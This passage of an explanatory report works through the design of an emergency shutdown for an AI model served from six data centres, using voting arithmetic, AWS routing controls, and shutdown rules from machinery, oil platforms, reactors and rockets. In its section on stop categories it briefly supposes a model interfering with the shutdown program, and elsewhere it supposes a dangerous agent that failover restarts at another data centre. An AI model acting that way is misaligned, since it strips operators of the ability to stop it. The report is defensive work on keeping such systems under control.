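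A third gauge also helps staff find faults. If there are only two gauges and they disagree, staff know that one is wrong but not which. If two of three show 40 bar and the other shows 50, they know to inspect the one showing 50 first.

They can then repair it without shutting down the plant, but they must decide how the system counts the missing vote. If it counts as a vote not to stop, both remaining gauges must register the danger, and the chance of a missed stop is about 2% until the repair is finished. If it counts as a vote to stop, either remaining gauge can cause a stop. With the example's figures, this would cause 0.04 false stops a year, or a chance of less than one in a thousand during a week-long repair. The second setting is usually better for a short repair, as long as somebody remembers to change it back afterwards.

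The arrangement also suits automatic detectors at a data centre, for the same reasons. It suits human decisions less well, because a second gauge responds almost immediately but a second person has to wake up, read the evidence and agree. Every vote has to arrive within the 30 minutes that the operator's time budget allows for the decision.

### Who counts the votes

The device that counts the votes can fail too. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, explains that repeating a calculation and taking a majority vote is not enough, because the components that count the votes are also unreliable. Von Neumann found ways around this, but they needed a great many components. In one of his estimates, reducing the error rate of a majority device from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10²⁰ took 60,000 times as many.

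A single central counter can cancel most of the benefit of extra triggers. If the counter fails one time in a thousand, the chance of a missed stop under 2-out-of-3 rises from 0.0003 to 0.0013. Moving to 3-out-of-5 then lowers it only to 0.001, because the counter causes nearly all the remaining failures.

The operator can avoid this by sending every vote to every data centre and having each actuator count them itself. A faulty counter then disables one actuator instead of the whole shutdown, and the operator can include the counter's failures in that actuator's 1%.

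### All six data centres have to stop

Extra triggers don't help when a data centre receives the order but keeps running. If each of the six data centres has a 1% chance of failing to stop, at least one keeps running in about 5.9% of shutdowns, the one in seventeen from the earlier example. Adding a second, independent actuator at each data centre, so that either one can stop it, reduces its failure rate to 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The chance that at least one of the six keeps running then falls to 1 − 0.9999^6, or about 0.06%.

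The trigger stage and the data centre stage must both work. A system of stages in series can be no more reliable than its least reliable stage, according to lecture notes from Auburn University. The next table combines the two stages and leaves out detection and the network.

| Triggers | Actuators at each data centre | Chance that a shutdown is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | 6.8% (1 in 15) |
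| 2-out-of-3 | One | 5.9% (1 in 17) |
| 3-out-of-5 | One | 5.9% (1 in 17) |
| One | Two | 1.1% (1 in 94) |
| 2-out-of-3 | Two | 0.09% (1 in 1,100) |
| 3-out-of-5 | Two | 0.06% (1 in 1,600) |

The simplest design has one trigger and six actuators, one at each data centre. All seven devices must work, and each adds about one percentage point to the chance of failure. An operator that spends its whole budget on five trigger sites gains little, because six of the seven points come from the actuators. It should first add a second actuator at every data centre. The single trigger is then the weakest part, and the operator should replace it with three. After that, the choice is closer. Two more triggers would cut the remaining risk by about a third, and six more actuators would cut it by about two thirds, so the triggers are the better buy if each device costs the same.

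False stops are another reason to spend on actuators first. Under a 1-out-of-N rule, one false vote shuts down the whole service. An actuator that operates by mistake stops only one data centre, and failover moves its customers to the other five. If each of the twelve actuators does this once in 50 years, the operator would lose a data centre this way about once every four years, which is a nuisance but doesn't stop the service. The operator can therefore require triggers to agree and still let either actuator stop its own data centre.

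Formal methods exist for larger systems. Bien's NASA report, *Optimum Allocation of Redundancy Among Subsystems Connected in Series*, covers how to get the most reliability for a fixed cost, or a fixed reliability for the least cost, in a chain of subsystems that each need at least k of their n units to work. With only two stages, the operator can do this by hand by comparing how much each possible purchase lowers the risk per dollar.

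Using more reliable parts is an alternative to adding more of them. Lyons (1962), in IBM's research journal, proposed redundancy to supplement, not replace, the most reliable components and the simplest possible design. The two approaches reinforce each other here. Halving every actuator's failure rate halves the chance of an incomplete stop when each data centre has one actuator, but cuts it by three quarters when each has two.

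If the operator needs only any five of the six data centres to stop, the chance of failure with single actuators is about 0.15% instead of 5.9%.

### Amazon's five-region switches

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a set of on/off switches for moving customers away from a failing copy of a service. It keeps the set in five regions, which are separate geographical areas with their own data centres. The switches are part of its Application Recovery Controller, and each one changes where the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses, directs new visitors. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Route 53 Application Recovery Controller* demonstrates the switches with a tic-tac-toe game running in Virginia and Oregon. An engineer turned the Virginia switch off and the Oregon switch on, and in less than a minute the game's address led to Oregon. At launch,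 a set of switches cost $2.50 an hour, or about $22,000 a year.

A customer can send a change to any of five endpoints, one in each region. AWS's *Amazon Region availability for routing control* says that the endpoints share the change with each other and that at least three must take part for it to succeed. All five agree within 5 seconds on average and 15 seconds at most. If each endpoint were unavailable 1% of the time, the chance of fewer than three being available would be about 1 in 100,000, as in the 3-out-of-5 row of the table. AWS's *Routing control components* warns that endpoints are regularly taken down for maintenance, so customers should try each in turn. With one down, three of the remaining four must work, and the chance of failure rises to about 1 in 1,700.

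One caller with valid credentials can change a switch, so the rule for giving an order is 1-out-of-5, while the rule for recording it is 3-out-of-5. The agreement among endpoints gives every region the same record of whether the switch is on or off but, unlike a vote among five people, does not protect against a caller who makes a mistake.

AWS's *Creating safety rules for routing control* describes two types of safety rule. An assertion rule rejects any change that would break a set condition, such as keeping at least one switch on. Documentation from Pulumi, a company that makes tools for configuring cloud services, gives the example of requiring at least two switches out of three. A gating rule adds a master switch that locks a group of others. An authorised person can override the rules in an emergency, according to AWS's *Overriding safety rules to reroute traffic*.

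Some single points of failure remain even with five regions. Changing a switch's state also requires working credentials and DNS, which AWS lists among the conditions that customers rely on. The facility for creating and deleting switches runs only in Oregon, and AWS's *Data and control planes for routing control* says it is not highly available, so an operator has to set up its switches before the emergency. AWS's *Best practices for routing control in ARC* recommends keeping a local copy of the five endpoint addresses and storing special credentials in a safe or a virtual vault.

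All of this is meant to keep a service available, and parts of it would work against an operator trying to stop everything. The most serious problem arises when every switch is off. AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 chooses records when health checking is configured* explains that if no destination in a group is healthy, the DNS service treats them all as healthy and picks one, because it has to give some answer. If someone overrode the safety rules and turned off all six data centres, customers could still be reaching the model.

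Under the same rules, the operator could avoid this by grouping the six data centres under a primary entry and adding a backup entry, with no health check, that leads to a holding page with no model behind it. Turning off all six switches would make the primary entry unhealthy, and new visitors would go to the holding page.

The safety rules would also have to change. A rule that at least one switch must stay on would block a full stop, so the operator would have to remove it or leave time for an override. A gating rule would be more helpful, because it could prevent automatic software from turning a data centre back on. But the operator must turn off the six switches before locking them, because locking them first would also block the stop.

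Even then, a change of address affects only new connections. AWS warns that existing ones can continue to use the old location, and its standard load balancer (the program that distributes requests among machines) keeps them open for up to an hour by default. AWS suggests reducing this to about five minutes, but the operator has allowed only two minutes to end the jobs. Agents already running inside a data centre may not depend on a customer's connection. To stop them, the operator would need a program at each data centre that reads the switch and operates the actuators when the switch is off.

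AWS's automatic health checks show how a system's purpose affects its voting rule. Checkers in several regions test whether a destination responds, and AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 determines whether a health check is healthy* states that the destination counts as healthy if more than 18% of them can reach it. With 100 checkers, at least 82 must report a failure before Route 53 sends users elsewhere. AWS chose this threshold so that a network problem near some of the checkers would not take a working destination out of service. For an operator using automatic detectors to stop a dangerous model, a missed stop is worse than an unnecessary one, so the operator should require far fewer detectors to agree.

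## Placing the switches: rules from industries that already do it

The calculations for the five triggers assume that a trigger works equally well anywhere. But its location affects whether anyone can reach it in time, whether it survives the emergency and how often somebody sets it off by mistake. Regulators and standards bodies have placement rules for machines, oil platforms, reactors, rockets and data centres. Most of the rules protect people close to the danger. An AI service seldom endangers the person at the switch, so the operator of the six data centres has to understand the reason for each rule before copying it.

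### Within reach of the people who see the danger

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), usually known as ISO 13850, is the international standard for emergency stops on machines. It requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop at any time, whatever else the machine is doing. IDEC, a switch manufacturer, quotes the rules on location in its guide *ISO13850*. Designers must put a stop device at every operator's control station unless a risk assessment shows that it is unnecessary. They must also put one anywhere else the assessment calls for it, such as at entrances, exits and the places where people load or unload the machine. A hand-operated button should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor.

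Long machines need several stop devices along their length. Leuze, which makes industrial sensors, cites a draft European standard for conveyors that allows up to 40 metres between stop devices on straight lines longer than 80 metres, as long as nobody is more than 20 metres from one. Walking 20 metres at a brisk 1.5 metres a second takes about 13 seconds.

The invented operator can express the same rule as a time limit. It allows 30 minutes for a decision, so the duty officer can be two floors from the trigger but not a 25-minute drive away. The trigger should be close to the people who watch the monitors, and its distance from the servers hardly matters.

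Offshore oil platforms apply the idea to a whole workplace. The American Petroleum Institute's *API RP 14C* (2001) describes an emergency shutdown system as a set of manual stations that stop all the wells and other production equipment. It lists where the stations should be:

- helicopter decks
- the stair landings on each deck
- boat landings
- the centre or both ends of a bridge between platforms
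- evacuation stations
- near the driller's console during drilling and well repairs
- near the main exits of the living quarters
- anywhere else needed to put a station within reach of every area

Most of these places are along escape routes, so somebody fleeing a fire can stop the platform without turning back. The station near the driller's console is there because the driller may be the first to notice trouble in a well. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency shutdown system* separately requires a station near the driller or the well-servicing operator when a crew completes a well on a platform where other wells are producing.

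The institute wrote its list as a recommendation, but US regulators have made it law. In June 2026 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) updated dozens of industry standards in the offshore regulations but kept the 2001 edition of this one. A newer edition has no legal force until the government adopts it in another rule.

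The simplest trigger on the platform is at the boat landing, where the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency shutdown (ESD) system* allows a loop of breakable synthetic tubing instead of a valve or electric switch. The loop doesn't have to be on the landing itself, but someone on a vessel alongside must be able to reach it. In a system that runs on air pressure, breaking the loop releases the air and starts the shutdown. A crew that has abandoned the platform can therefore still shut it down without a key or a working control room. The operator of an AI service needs something similar, because an attack that locks staff out of their usual accounts could also lock them out of the usual triggers.

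The same rule requires the platform's owner to keep a diagram of the shutdown system in a convenient place, such as the platform or the nearest field office. The invented operator should keep a printed diagram of its own system at every trigger site, since an online copy may be on the system that has failed.

### How much each button stops

In machinery engineering, a stop device's span of control is the equipment it controls. By default, each device must stop the whole machine. According to the clauses that IDEC quotes, designers may divide a large installation into several spans if stopping everything could create new dangers or disrupt production unnecessarily. They must then make clear at each button what it stops. Pressing one button must not increase the risk in any span or prevent a stop in another. Spans can overlap, as Leuze points out, and where appropriate a button should stop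 everything visible from it.

A button at one of the six data centres could stop only that data centre or all six. Stopping only one seems to fit the exception, but if staff do so because a dangerous agent is running there, a scheduler's failover may restart the agent at another data centre, in a different span. A local button should therefore also impose the freeze described earlier on every data centre.

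Under the standard, neither the red button nor its yellow background should carry any text because, IDEC explains, a worker who can't read the language might hesitate. The American Petroleum Institute instead tells designers to mark each station with its shutdown function. Since staff on three continents may not share a first language, the invented operator could use the same colours and the same action at every trigger, with a simple map showing which data centres will stop.

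ISO also requires the emergency stop to be designed so that the person deciding whether to press the button does not have to consider the effects. This is harder for a model that hospitals or banks may depend on. A duty officer who has to work out which customers will suffer is likely to press too late. The operator can prepare by telling critical customers to arrange a substitute and by choosing a safe state that it can accept whenever somebody presses. A false stop can still do harm, but the operator will have weighed that harm beforehand, when designing the system.

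How abruptly the machine stops is another design choice. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

| Category | On a machine | A possible equivalent for a served model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remove power immediately | Open the breaker that feeds the servers |
| 1 | Stop under control with the power on, then remove it | End the jobs, save the logs, then cut the power |
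| 2 | Stop under control and leave the power on | Pause the jobs and keep the model loaded in memory |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Some machines need category 1 because their brakes run on electricity, and cutting the power first would let a heavy part coast. For an AI service, category 1 preserves evidence and lets jobs finish a critical step. An operator who suspects that the model is interfering with the shutdown program should use category 0. A paused model may be useful to investigators, but under the machinery rule a pause would not count as an emergency stop, because one command could restart the model.

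Even a full stop leaves some equipment running. ISO says an emergency stop must not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people, and the American Petroleum Institute wants a platform's generators and firefighting systems to be able to keep running. At a data centre, the equivalents include door locks, cameras, logs and the electricity meters used to confirm the stop. These should be on a separate power circuit from the servers.

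The stop must also last until somebody deliberately resets the stop device. On a machine, no start command can take effect before then, and the reset alone must not start the machine. The manual must tell staff not to release the button until they have found out why somebody pressed it. In the six data centres, an actuator should likewise reject every command to start a job, including automatic commands from a scheduler, until staff reset the actuator.

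### A second place to stop from

Staff normally control a nuclear reactor from one room, and regulators require a means of shutting it down from somewhere else. General Design Criterion 19, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, first requires that people be able to stay in the control room through an accident without receiving more than 5 rem of radiation, the usual annual limit for US nuclear workers. *Control Room Habitability*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), adds hazardous chemicals, fire and smoke to the dangers the room has to withstand.

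The criterion also covers the loss of the control room. In the text reproduced by the NRC, equipment at "appropriate locations outside the control room" must allow a prompt hot shutdown, in which the chain reaction has stopped but the cooling water is still hot and under pressure. The equipment must include the instruments and controls needed to keep the reactor safe in that state. It must also make a later cold shutdown possible, with the water cooled below its normal boiling point, although staff may need special procedures for this.

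A trigger alone would not meet this requirement, because a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor stops, and somebody has to watch the temperature and run the pumps. The invented operator has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Staff who order a stop from a reserve site must be able to see whether the six data centres have stopped, so the site needs the power readings and the test requests as well as a button.

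Fire rules that followed the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama make the requirement more specific. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, at least one set of hot-shutdown equipment must remain undamaged after a single fire and be controllable from either the control room or an emergency control station. A fire may damage both sets of cold-shutdown equipment if the plant can repair one within 72 hours. An AI operator could likewise require that ending jobs work at once from the reserve site, but allow revoking every credential to wait for repairs.

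Building a second control panel is easier than making it independent of the first. If both panels are wired to the same pump, a fire in the control room could cause a short circuit that switches the pump off while staff at the emergency panel are trying to run it. To prevent this, plants use transfer switches, which staff turn to connect the pump to the emergency panel and disconnect the wires from the control room.

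In 1985 the NRC warned plants about a weakness in some of these arrangements. A short circuit in the control room could blow a fuse in the pump's control circuit before anyone turned the transfer switch. If the emergency panel depended on the same fuse, its controls would not work when staff arrived. The transfer switch can solve this problem by connecting separate fuses.

A shared login service could do the same to a shutdown system. Suppose the main operations centre and the reserve site both check passwords with one service. If an attacker at the main centre locks every account, staff who then travel to the reserve site can't log in there either. The reserve site needs its own credentials, which the actuators can check without the shared service. It also needs a way to tell the actuators to ignore the main centre, so that an attacker there can't reverse the stop.

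The reactor industry keeps its second control position fairly close to the first. In safety documents for a reactor design under review in Britain, GE Vernova lists a main control room, a secondary control room and an off-site facility, which it describes as support. Keeping the second position on site makes sense for a reactor because staff may have to operate valves by hand. The operator of six data centres has no equivalent reason to put its reserve trigger beside the main one.

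### Following a rocket along its flight path

A rocket that leaves its planned path can threaten a town within minutes. US launch ranges therefore require large rockets to carry a flight termination system, which destroys the rocket or shuts off its engines. For decades a safety officer on the ground watched the tracking data and, if necessary, sent the order by radio. The radio signal needs a clear line to the rocket, which soon drops below the launch site's horizon. The range at Cape Canaveral therefore also used transmitters further down the Florida coast and on islands such as Antigua, and controllers switched from one transmitter to the next as the rocket flew.

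The safety officer stayed in one place while the transmitters covered everywhere the rocket could go. Data centres don't move, but failover can shift work between them. The operator's stop order should therefore reach every place where the model could start, even if no copy is running there today.

RCC 319, the flight termination standard of the US military's Range Commanders Council, requires two independently powered receivers on the rocket, either of which can end the flight (a 1-out-of-2 arrangement). Operators guard against false stops by sending two commands, first one to arm the system and then one to fire it.

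The standard sets a reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence, so engineers should be 95% sure the system will work at least 999 times in 1,000. Proving this by tests alone would take about 3,000 successes in a row, because a system that worked exactly 99.9% of the time would have a 5% chance of passing that many. Since firing the system destroys it, builders rely on analysis, duplicate parts and tests of components.

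On the assumed figures, the operator's design with 2-out-of-3 triggers and two actuators at each data centre just meets the rocket standard, with about 0.9 incomplete shutdowns per 1,000 orders. This comparison favours the operator, because the figures leave out the network and are calculated as if failures were independent.

On newer rockets, an on-board computer works out the rocket's position from satellite navigation and motion sensors, and ends the flight if the rocket breaks limits that engineers loaded before launch. SpaceX first relied on such a system for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017. Ending the flight no longer requires a radio order, so the chain of transmitters becomes unnecessary.

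Three months later, safety officers in New Zealand ended Rocket Lab's first Electron flight after equipment on the ground lost the rocket's data. The company's investigation found that the rocket had been flying normally and that a contractor had set up the ground equipment incorrectly. An on-board system would not have depended on that equipment.

It would still have depended on the explosives. During the first flight of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023, the on-board system ordered the rocket's destruction and, by SpaceX's account, all the detonators fired. But the rocket broke up only after an unexpected delay. An operator that checks only whether its breakers opened could likewise conclude too early that its equipment has shut down.

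An automatic detector in each data centre would have the same advantage as the on-board computer, because it could act when the links between continents were down. But a rocket's detector has an easier job, because engineers can draw a line on a map and calculate whether the rocket will cross it. Nobody can yet define the limits of acceptable behaviour for an AI agent as clearly, so for now the local detector is better suited to imposing the freeze than to ordering a full stop.

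### The power-off button by the data centre door

Many data centres already have an emergency stop. Article 645 of the US National Electrical Code, which covers information technology equipment rooms, calls for a way to disconnect all the electronic equipment in a room or zone. A similar control must turn off the dedicated air conditioning and close the dampers that keep smoke from spreading. The rule exists mainly for firefighters, who need to know that the equipment has no power before they use water near it.

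The power-off button therefore also has to disconnect the batteries from the servers, so that backup power can't keep them running. It would make a good second actuator at each data centre, because it works on a different principle from the program that ends the jobs. But it stops the servers abruptly, turns off the cooling with them, and in a shared building may cut the power to other companies' equipment.

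Older editions of the code put the button at the room's main exits. This helped people fleeing a fire, but visitors and contractors also passed the button every day. The evidence on accidental presses is mostly anecdotal. In one well-known case, the blogging site LiveJournal went down in January 2005 after somebody pressed the power-off button at the Seattle data centre that housed its servers. The site took much longer to recover than the power did because its staff had to check and repair databases.

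A rough calculation shows why operators dislike having many buttons. Suppose each of the six data centres has four buttons, and people press each one by accident once in 200 years. The 24 buttons would then cause about one accidental power cut every eight years.

The 2011 edition of the code relaxed the rule. It required the buttons to be in approved locations that authorised staff and emergency responders could reach easily in a fire, rather than at the main exits, and it expressly allowed extra measures against unintended use. It also let some critical facilities do without the remote buttons if they had an approved procedure for cutting the power and air, qualified staff always available to advise firefighters, and suitable fire detection and suppression. Other data centres can avoid the requirement because Article 645 is largely optional. Designers follow it in exchange for more flexible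 wiring rules, and those who use the ordinary wiring rules can leave the button out.

Machinery rules moved in a similar direction. Before the 2015 revision of ISO 13850, designers could not put a guard around an emergency stop on machines such as machine tools, according to IDEC. They now can if the guard is needed to prevent unintended use and other measures are impracticable. They should first look for a better location, and the guard must not make the stop harder to press in an emergency. The standard gives exits as an example of where to put stop devices, but it also suggests keeping them away from busy areas, and exits can be busy.

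The operator can't assume that all six data centres have a power-off button, or that its own staff are allowed to use it. It should ask each building's owner where the button is, what it disconnects and whether it cuts the batteries off from the servers. If the operator uses the button as an actuator, leaving it to on-site staff is safer than connecting it to a network. A remote connection would give an attacker a way to cut the power and would bypass the precautions the code allows against accidental presses.

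### Placing the five triggers

All these industries let staff order a stop from more than one place or, with newer rockets, put the decision on board. They differ over how close the trigger should be to the danger. Machine operators need a button within arm's reach, while reactor staff need one that still works if the control room is lost. Platforms have both kinds. They can put a full shutdown within reach of almost everyone because only the crew and a few visitors are on board. A trigger that shuts down an AI service on three continents needs far more protection from misuse, and each extra site with a trigger has to be guarded too.

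The invented operator can meet both needs by giving nearby and distant triggers different spans. Each data centre gets one local button, which stops that data centre alone and imposes the freeze everywhere. A data centre cut off by a broken cable could still be stopped this way. The five trigger sites are elsewhere, and any two of them can order a full stop. One possible arrangement is:

| Trigger site | Continent | Staff | Reason for the location |
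|---|---|---|---|
| First operations centre | A | Staff who watch the monitors | Close to the people likely to notice trouble first |
| Security team's office | A, in another city | Security staff | Different people and a separate building |
| Second operations centre | B | Staff who watch the monitors | As for the first centre |
| Reserve site | B, in another city | Normally empty, with staff on call nearby | Works if attackers or a fire disable an operations centre |
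| Third operations centre | C | Staff who watch the monitors | As for the first centre |

None of the five sites is in the same building as a data centre, so a fire among the servers can't also destroy a trigger. No continent has more than two sites. If a cable fault or a legal order cut off all of continent A, the other three sites would remain, and any two of them could still order a stop. With the assumed 1% failure rate for each trigger, the chance of a missed stop would be about 0.03%. If A had three of the five sites, only two would remain, both would have to work, and the chance of a missed stop would rise to 2%.

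Requiring two votes departs from the machinery rule that one human action must be enough. The freeze partly makes up for this, because a single vote from any of the five sites could impose it at once while a second person considers the full stop, much as a rocket's first command arms the system and its second fires it. Counting the six local buttons, 11 triggers could impose a freeze. If each did so falsely 0.02 times a year, the operator would have one false freeze about every four and a half years. A false press of a local button would also stop a data centre. At the same rate, this would happen about once every eight years across the six buttons.

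Staffing may be a greater problem than distance. Keeping one person at a post around the clock takes about five employees, so staffing all five sites continuously would take about 25. A cheaper plan is to staff each continent's sites during its working day and have people on call at other times. Only one site would then be staffed at some hours. If a vote arrived from that site 99% of the time and from each of the four people on call 90% of the time, fewer than two votes would arrive in about 1 emergency in 7,400. But if the people on call couldn't vote until their next shift, a full stop would be impossible whenever only one site was staffed.

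People on call could live near their site or carry a portable trigger. Machinery rules allow portable emergency stops, some of which also stop the machine if they lose their wireless signal. To keep workers from grabbing a disconnected one, the clauses quoted by IDEC require at least one permanently available stop device on the machine itself and a way to tell live devices from dead ones, such as a light in the button, a cover for inactive devices or proper storage. The invented operator should keep a fixed trigger at each of the five sites and give every portable one an indicator that lights up only while the actuators can receive its vote. Without the indicator, somebody could press a dead trigger and believe that the vote had counted.

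## Finding what could disable several sites at once

The invented operator's five trigger sites are in five different cities, so a fire can destroy only one of them. But all five may check passwords with the same login service, run the same software and get their updates from the same team. A fault in the service, the software or an update could disable every trigger. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or defect disables several supposedly independent devices together. The calculations so far have left out such failures, and including them changes most of the results.

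*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), a study of Norwegian oil and gas installations, separates the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor that lets it spread to several devices. A faulty calibration method, for example, is a root cause, and it disables a whole group of pressure gauges if staff use it on all of them. Placing switches at distant sites removes only one coupling factor, shared location. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, lists others that remain, including shared design, software, procedures and staff.

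### The beta factor

The most common way to calculate the effect of shared failures is the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced in 1975. It uses a single number, β, the share of a component's failures that also affect its duplicates. The reliability formulas in IEC 61508-6, part of the international standard for electronic safety systems, include β.

If each trigger fails with probability p, the model splits p into a shared part, βp, and an independent part, (1 − β)p. Two triggers under a 1-out-of-2 rule miss a stop if both fail independently or if the shared cause occurs:

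P(missed stop) ≈ ((1 − β) × p)² + β × p

With p at 1% and β at 5%, the independent part is 0.0095² = 0.00009 and the shared part is 0.0005. They add up to about 0.0006, or 1 missed stop in 1,700 orders, instead of the 1 in 10,000 calculated earlier. Rausand and Lundteigen's version of the formula, which averages over the time between tests, gives nearly the same answer.

The next table applies the same method to larger groups.

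| Rule | Missed stops per 10,000 orders, β = 0 | β = 2.5% | β = 5% | β = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-out-of-2 | 1 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 15.7 |
| 1-out-of-3 | 0.01 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| 2-out-of-3 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 17.2 |
| 3-out-of-5 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 15.1 |
| 2-out-of-5 | 0.0005 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 |

At a beta of 5%, adding sites can't bring missed stops below 5 in 10,000, because it doesn't reduce the failures that sites share. For an operator with two triggers under a 1-out-of-2 rule, adding a third lowers missed stops from 5.9 to 5.0 in 10,000, while halving beta lowers them to 3.5. With 2-out-of-3, adding a fourth trigger (5.0) helps about as much as halving beta (5.3). After that, another site makes almost no difference, while halving beta halves the missed stops.

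The model is crude because it assumes every shared cause disables all the triggers. Some causes disable only two or three, and extra sites help against those. In a 2-out-of-3 group, losing two triggers is enough to block a stop, so the standard increases beta by half. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of training slides, applies this correction to three pressure gauges. For the operator's triggers, the same correction would raise the 2-out-of-3 figure from 7.7 to about 10 in 10,000.

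Shared causes also produce false stops. If 5% of false votes come from a cause that affects all the triggers, a 2-out-of-3 group would stop falsely about once in 850 years instead of once in 5,000.

Shared failures add more risk at the actuators than at the triggers, because each of the six data centres has its own pair of actuators. When failures were independent, the operator's design with 2-out-of-3 triggers and two actuators per data centre just met the rocket standard, with 0.9 incomplete shutdowns per 1,000 orders. With a beta of 5% throughout, there are about 4.3 per 1,000, and the actuators cause 3.5 of them.

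The same thing happens in ordinary plant equipment. In the 61508 Association's worked example, two shutdown valves back each other up, and beta, the fraction of a valve's failures that come from causes shared with the other, is 10%. By the standard's formula, shared causes account for about nine tenths of the pair's failures.

### How well anyone knows beta

Engineers estimate beta using judgement, a checklist or failure records. The checklist in IEC 61508-6 has 37 questions covering eight kinds of defence, according to *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat. The total score gives a beta of 0.5% to 5% for a logic solver and 1% to 10% for a sensor or valve. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many questions are ambiguous, that nobody has explained the scores, and that one or two improvements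 may not change the result.

Field data suggest that the checklist's range is too low for some equipment. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six installations with the staff who worked there. They proposed a beta of 12% for shutdown valves, 15% for gas detectors and 20% for fire dampers, where the industry's data handbook had used 5% to 7%. For a given type of equipment, some installations had no common-cause failures, while others had far more than expected.

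Even with good records, the estimate of beta depends on how one counts. Among 346 level gauges, Hauge and colleagues found 54 dangerous faults that automatic checks had missed. Thirteen of these came from three events, which disabled nine, two and two gauges. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a beta of 24%. Counting each event as if it had disabled only two gauges gives 13%. A third method assumes that the gauges work in groups of nine and gives 18%.

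Nobody has comparable records for AI shutdown systems. The standard's checklist may not transfer well either, since Interoperable Europe's *IEC 61508-6:2010* describes it as a method for hardware-related failures, and the operator's triggers depend heavily on software. The 5% in the running example is therefore an assumption and may be too low. The operator should repeat the calculations at 15% and prefer designs that look acceptable at both. At 15%, going from three triggers to five prevents only about 2 missed stops in 10,000. The better reason to have five is still that duty officers may not respond in time.

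### Causes and their remedies

It helps to sort shared causes by what would remove them, because a remedy for one kind often does nothing for another.

| Shared cause | Main remedy | How the remedy can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Fire, flood, storm or attack | Distance | The event reaches further than the designer expected |
| Power, network or login service | Separate supplies | Two suppliers depend on the same cable or substation |
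| Software and settings | Different designs, or release in stages | Different programmers make the same mistake |
| Staff, supplier or owner | Separate organisations | Both follow the same faulty procedure |

#### Physical events

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks in the seal around cables passing through a wall. The flame set fire to foam in the seal. The fire burned for about seven hours, damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems. Staff shut down both running reactors and used other pumps to keep the fuel covered with water.

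The plant had duplicate cooling systems, but their cables ran close enough together for one fire to damage them all. US rules now require plants to protect duplicate cables from each other. One option is a barrier that withstands fire for three hours. Another is a gap of more than 20 feet with nothing flammable in it, plus fire detectors and automatic suppression. A plan of the plant that marked only the pumps would not have revealed the problem. The invented operator should likewise trace its network cables, because two of its sites could use different carriers whose fibres share a trench.

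Twenty feet of separation can be enough to protect against a fire, but other events reach much further. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, Amazon divides each cloud region into zones, each with one or more data centres and its own power and network connections. Zones in a region can be up to about 100 kilometres apart, and Amazon designs them so that one power cut, earthquake, fire, tornado or flood should not affect them all. An AWS executive quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *AWS infrastructure SVP criticizes how Azure and Google Cloud define availability regions* said that the benefit of distance diminishes "after a handful of miles".

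That may be true of the hazards on Amazon's list, which does not include war. On 1 March 2026, during Iranian attacks on the Gulf states, objects struck a data centre in one of the three AWS zones in the United Arab Emirates. The next morning, according to MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026), AWS said a power problem had affected another zone. AWS later confirmed that drones had directly hit two facilities. Two of the three zones remained "significantly impaired", according to the status update quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026).

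The third zone was working normally, but some services there had trouble because they depended on the damaged zones. Customers in the region also reported errors with the AWS management console and command-line tools. An operator that planned to use those tools to stop its servers might have found the tools unreliable even in the undamaged zone.

A drone strike near an AWS facility in Bahrain damaged one zone in March, and disruption to a second zone in April took the whole region offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that by September AWS had given up on recovering data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. AWS said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services were designed to withstand (*Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

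EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the UAE is considering spreading a planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country. Spreading it out would limit the damage from one strike but would not protect against a war that reaches the whole country. The invented operator is better protected because its trigger sites are on three continents and any two can order a stop.

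#### Shared supplies

Devices that look separate can share a power source. Hauge and colleagues describe a plant where several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. All of them used pressure from one hydraulic unit, and a recent overhaul of that unit had probably left air in the lines. A second valve on the same unit would not have helped.

For the invented operator, the equivalent could be a login service, a clock that every site uses to check whether a message is recent, or the internet's address directory. Designers should enter each shared service they know about as a separate item in the calculation instead of including it in beta. If the login service is unavailable in one emergency out of 1,000, it adds 10 missed stops per 10,000 orders, twice as many as the entire shared part at a beta of 5%. Giving every trigger separate credentials, like those the reserve site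 needs, would remove all 10.

#### Shared software and settings

The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 spread around the world without physical damage. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites from data centres in hundreds of cities. One of its programs scores how likely visitors are to be bots, using a settings file that the company refreshes every five minutes. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of the file. Normal files had about 60 entries, but the new one exceeded a limit of 200. Cloudflare's systems sent it to every machine, and the software that read it crashed.

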